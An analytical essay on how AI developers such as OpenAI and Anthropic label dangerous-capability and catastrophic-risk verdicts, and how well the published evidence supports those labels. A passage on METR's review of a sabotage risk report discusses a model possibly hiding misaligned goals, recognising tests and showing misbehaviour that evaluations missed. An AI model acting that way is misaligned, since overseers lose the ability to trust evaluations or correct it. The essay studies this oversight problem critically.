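Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI went further and said Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later, it began to release a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

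Astra may have had the same abilities on both dates, with better evidence on the second, so the change over 25 days doesn't show a rise in danger. The pause shows that a developer can act on "cannot rule out" without waiting for a finding. The release makes sense only if "Critical" refers to the model without its safeguards. The label doesn't indicate whether those safeguards hold well enough.

A developer may present the same judgment as a finding, an assumption and a possibility in a single document. In the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Later in the card, it says it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes the threshold, and lists it among models it has "conservatively treated" as passing. After the test results, it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The protections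 are the same in all three cases, but a reader who stops at the summary will think Anthropic has established something it has only assumed.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Some tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability but can't show that it has one. They measure a skill that the dangerous task requires, so a model that fails them even after serious efforts to elicit the skill can't do the task. A model that passes may still lack other things the task requires. Anthropic describes its tests of biological sequence design as "necessary but insufficient" indicators.

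Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. They give it a test that 98% of models with the capability and 60% of models without it would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it has the capability falls to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 29%. As models improve in general, more models without the capability also pass. Once 95% of them do, passing raises the estimate only from 20% to 20.5%, which hardly justifies running the test.

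By then the test has saturated, and the developer can no longer use it to rule anything out. This has happened to many of Anthropic's tests. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that the company no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them.

To show that a model has a dangerous capability, evaluators need a test that a model without it would almost certainly fail. They can run such a test for hacking by letting a model attack a realistic network from start to finish. For biological weapons, they can't ethically run the whole process, so they can test only parts of it. This may be why OpenAI could declare a cyber threshold reached, while Anthropic has treated its models as having CB-1 capabilities for more than a year without being sure that they do.

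Between "failed a necessary test" and "did the dangerous thing" lies a wide gap, and experts fill it with judgement.

### The CB-2 finding for Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. The automated tests alone would not have led Anthropic to this conclusion. In one test, the model had to predict and design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. It scored above the 75th percentile of 57 people from the top of the US labour market in this field, Anthropic's lower benchmark for notable capability. In another, it had to predict which modified virus shells would assemble correctly. Using reasoning alone, it beat a specialised protein model, the only benchmark for that test.

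Anthropic based its finding mainly on reports from people who worked with the model. Reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however they asked. It didn't challenge weak plans, sometimes misreported what published papers had found, and gave doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. These errors matter because CB-2 is about replacing expertise, and users need expertise to catch them. No expert rated the model's help at the level of a world-leading specialist.

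Some evidence points the other way. In the exercise on protecting crops, the best team of generalists outscored a team with plant specialists on every measure, and seven of the nine participants who were asked thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But the specialists were biologists with PhDs, not the few world-leading experts in the CB-2 definition, and the task was defensive, so the exercise doesn't settle whether the model can replace the rarest expertise.

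The testers also mostly used an earlier version without refusal training, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are worse in that version than in the final one. If so, the tests made the final model look less capable than it is. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence.

An independent review of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but warned that little would have to change for that verdict to be wrong. The verdict depends on the opinions of a few experts. The reviewers estimated that human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. They also objected that no outside organisation had checked the conclusion on chemical and biological risk, although METR had tested the model for risks from automated research.

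The evidence for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was thinner. Anthropic ran only automated tests on it, and it did about as well as Mythos 5 on most and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged it less capable than Mythos 5, and therefore below CB-2, partly because of a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in the other.

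If the two models were equally likely to finish, and only one of the three runs did, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was Mythos 5's. The count is therefore almost no evidence of a difference between the models. Anthropic's observations of the runs are somewhat better evidence, because Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work both times, but both of those runs used an early version of Opus 5.

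Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 doesn't reach CB-2 but still restricted the model's help with sensitive biology. It had done the same for Mythos 5 but not for Opus 5. Readers will learn more about how worried the company is from these protections than from the label.

### Do the reports support their labels?

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, looked at reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on their models of early 2025. He criticizes the companies for giving results, often strong ones, and then declaring the model safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. He doesn't argue that the models were dangerous.

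OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and scored near the top of the scale on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that the model was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but didn't say what score would show that it had reached that point. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area, and published the results of six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but that doesn't rule out both being dangerous.

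In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, though one model, Deep Research, solved 70% of them. Stein-Perlman grants that Google DeepMind's cyber results were low enough to suggest that its model was safe. He wants companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them, and say what would change their minds.

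The Mythos 5.1 card meets about half of this request. Anthropic sets out benchmarks for each automated test, describes the weaknesses that decided the CB-2 verdict, and admits doubts. But the model exceeded most of those benchmarks without changing the verdict, and Anthropic doesn't say what the experts would have had to report for the verdict to be "crossed". Readers therefore still can't tell what would change the company's mind, which is what Stein-Perlman asked.

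METR had access to unpublished material when it reviewed two of Anthropic's verdicts on Claude Opus 4.6. It accepted both verdicts but criticised the arguments for them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models pose a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's other tests had mostly saturated, so it relied on a survey of 16 of its staff. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

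The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have been the same as if they had all thought it was 0.1%. Such answers therefore can't support the words "very low", however many people give them. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

Five participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but warned that asking only the worried respondents to explain themselves could bias the results downward. METR published its review in two versions because it expected Anthropic to correct the report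 in response.

METR also found that ruling out full automation is not enough to rule out the danger. Progress could still speed up dramatically if AI systems did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons outside the report, mainly its own tests and the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

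METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR agreed fully with Anthropic's assessment of five of the eight routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and mostly with the other three. But it was uncertain about one of four supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might recognise the tests, and METR knew of mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR also noted that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion.

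Here too, METR relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. This evidence is reasonable, but new incidents can easily undermine it. When Anthropic later raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", it cited newly disclosed incidents as the reason.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviews are the best outside check on these verdicts so far, and they show that a label can be right even when the published argument for it is weak. However, a reader with only the company's report could reasonably have doubted the label.

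### What "very low" means to different readers

METR and Anthropic both use the words "very low", but they may not mean the same probability. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

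Readers can misinterpret a probability term even when it has a published definition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the panel's reports, and their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. The estimates were closer to the official meaning when the sentences included the numbers beside the words.

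Someone might call the risk of a catastrophe "very low" if its chance were 1 in 100 a year, or if it were 1 in 100,000. Over ten years, the first adds up to almost 10% and the second to 0.01%. The verdicts in Anthropic's February table come with neither a number nor a time span.

The verdicts can also refer to two kinds of risk. Anthropic assesses both the marginal risk, which its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and the absolute risk, which would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. A developer whose models are slightly weaker than its rivals' adds little marginal risk, however dangerous the whole industry has become. A reader who sees only "very low" in a headline won't know that there are two kinds of risk.

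A risk estimate can be a wide range, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year", which shows the uncertainty and gives other people a claim they can disagree with. This would address the objection that a figure would look too precise because nobody has the data to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

### Order without distance

"Low" is a higher risk than "very low", but the labels don't show how much higher. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal. Its labels can be used to rank risks if the same people apply the same definitions, but they can't be meaningfully added or averaged.

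Suppose someone compares two developers by turning the labels "very low", "low", "moderate" and "high" into the numbers 1 to 4. Developer A has two risks rated very low and one rated high, for an average of 2. Developer B has two rated low and one rated moderate, for an average of 2.3, so B looks worse. But if each step up the scale means ten times the risk, the values are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. A then averages 334 and B averages 40, so A looks worse. The ranking reversed even though the labels stayed the same, because it depends on numbers that the person made up.

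Labels from different companies can't even be ranked against each other, because their definitions differ. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with basic technical training and known weapons. OpenAI asks whether the model helps them create such a threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether it significantly helps them create and deploy a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A model could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so "High" from OpenAI and "CB-1 not reached" from Anthropic could describe the same abilities.

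Even one company's verdicts on one risk are hard to read as a series. These are Anthropic's verdicts on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models:

| Date | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
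| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The table's first entry comes from a pilot report in which Anthropic described the risk as it stood that summer. Plotted on a chart, the table would show a flat line and then a step up after Opus 5. But Anthropic believed the risk had already risen with Mythos Preview, which was more capable and worked more independently than earlier models. The label didn't change then because it covers a range of risk levels, and the increase fell within that range.

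Anthropic attributes the step from "very low" to "low" to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The step doesn't record a measured increase in risk. Anthropic made the change in its August risk report, which covers its models as of 15 July, including Claude Fable 5, so it was revising its view of existing models. It had called the risk from Opus 5 very low by comparison with Fable 5, which it rated very low at the time. Opus 5 was the best-aligned model Anthropic had tested, according to its automated audit of behaviour, but if the company had released it a month later, it might well have called the same model's risk "low".

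Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to choose a higher label. Suppose a company is sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. It then learns something that leaves it only 90% confident in that figure, with a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. Its overall estimate rises about elevenfold, to 0.11%, although it has observed no change in the model. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" may be justified in this way, but it isn't evidence that Opus 5.5 behaves worse than Opus 5.

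Labels that combine likelihood and severity can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one, a problem Cox (2008) analysed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a rating to each combination of a probability category and a harm category. Suppose a probability of more than 10% counts as "possible" and anything less as "unlikely", and more than 1,000 deaths counts as "severe". A hazard with a 9% chance of killing 100,000 people is unlikely and severe, and is rated "medium". A hazard with an 11% chance of killing 1,100 people is possible and severe, and is rated "high". The matrix rates the second hazard higher, although its expected number of deaths is 121 and the first hazard's is 9,000.

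Cox showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can do worse than chance when the most harmful events are also the least likely, as is the case with catastrophic risks from AI. A company that ranks its dangers by label could therefore focus on the wrong one. The alternative, multiplying probability by harm, needs estimates that nobody has for a novel biological weapon, so Cox's result supports abandoning ranking by label more than it supports any particular replacement.

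### Labels as triggers

The best defence of these labels is that they are meant to trigger protections, not to measure risk. If a company had to agree on a probability before it acted, people who wanted to release the model could dispute the estimate indefinitely. Defining the categories in advance shortens that dispute.

Suppose that protections cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units if the model has the dangerous capability. They are worth having whenever the probability that it does is above 1%. An expert who puts that probability at 10% and one who puts it at 60% should therefore both favor the protections. This is the reasoning behind treating a threshold as reached while experts still disagree about whether it has been. Anthropic applies it when it writes that, once the relevant protections are in place, determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less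 consequential".

Stein-Perlman doubts that evaluation results affect companies' decisions much. The protections for Opus 4 and the pause in work on Astra suggest that they sometimes do. But his doubt still matters, because the defence holds only if the company sets the trigger beforehand and then acts on it.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold doesn't fully meet this condition. Its earlier wording concerned helping threat actors create and deploy novel weapons. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced this with the language about substituting for scarce expertise, and described the change as a clarification. The new wording is more precise but seems harder to satisfy, so a model that falls short of it might have met the old one. Anthropic also restricted biology help in Mythos 5 and 5.1, although no threshold required it to. That was cautious, but a company can remove protections it added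 voluntarily.

The definition also makes "not crossed" the easier conclusion to defend. An attack with a novel weapon requires successful design, testing, production and release. Evaluators would need evidence about the whole sequence to find that a model has crossed CB-2, and they can't ethically collect it. They can find that it hasn't by pointing to a single step where the model is weak. This reasoning is sound if the weakness is real, but not if evaluators have treated a step they haven't tested well as one the model can't do.

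One proposal is to keep the present thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would cover a single bottleneck, such as planning an experiment or carrying it out, and would depend on something the developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to protections for each level. Partial evidence would then be enough to increase protection, and the developer would have to justify not increasing it.

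Google DeepMind already does something similar by setting alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the level itself. Readers could learn from this that a later version might reach the level within months, which they could not have learned from "reached" or "not reached" alone.

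Warning levels would still require judgement. Somebody has to choose the numbers, and the result of a trial with ten people per group can fall on either side of a limit by chance. Developers can also change the numbers, as Anthropic did when it lowered its limit for critical failures in virus protocols from 4.5 to 1.8 between two models. But outsiders could see both limits and argue about whether that change was sensible, whereas a verdict such as "low" gives them no number to dispute.
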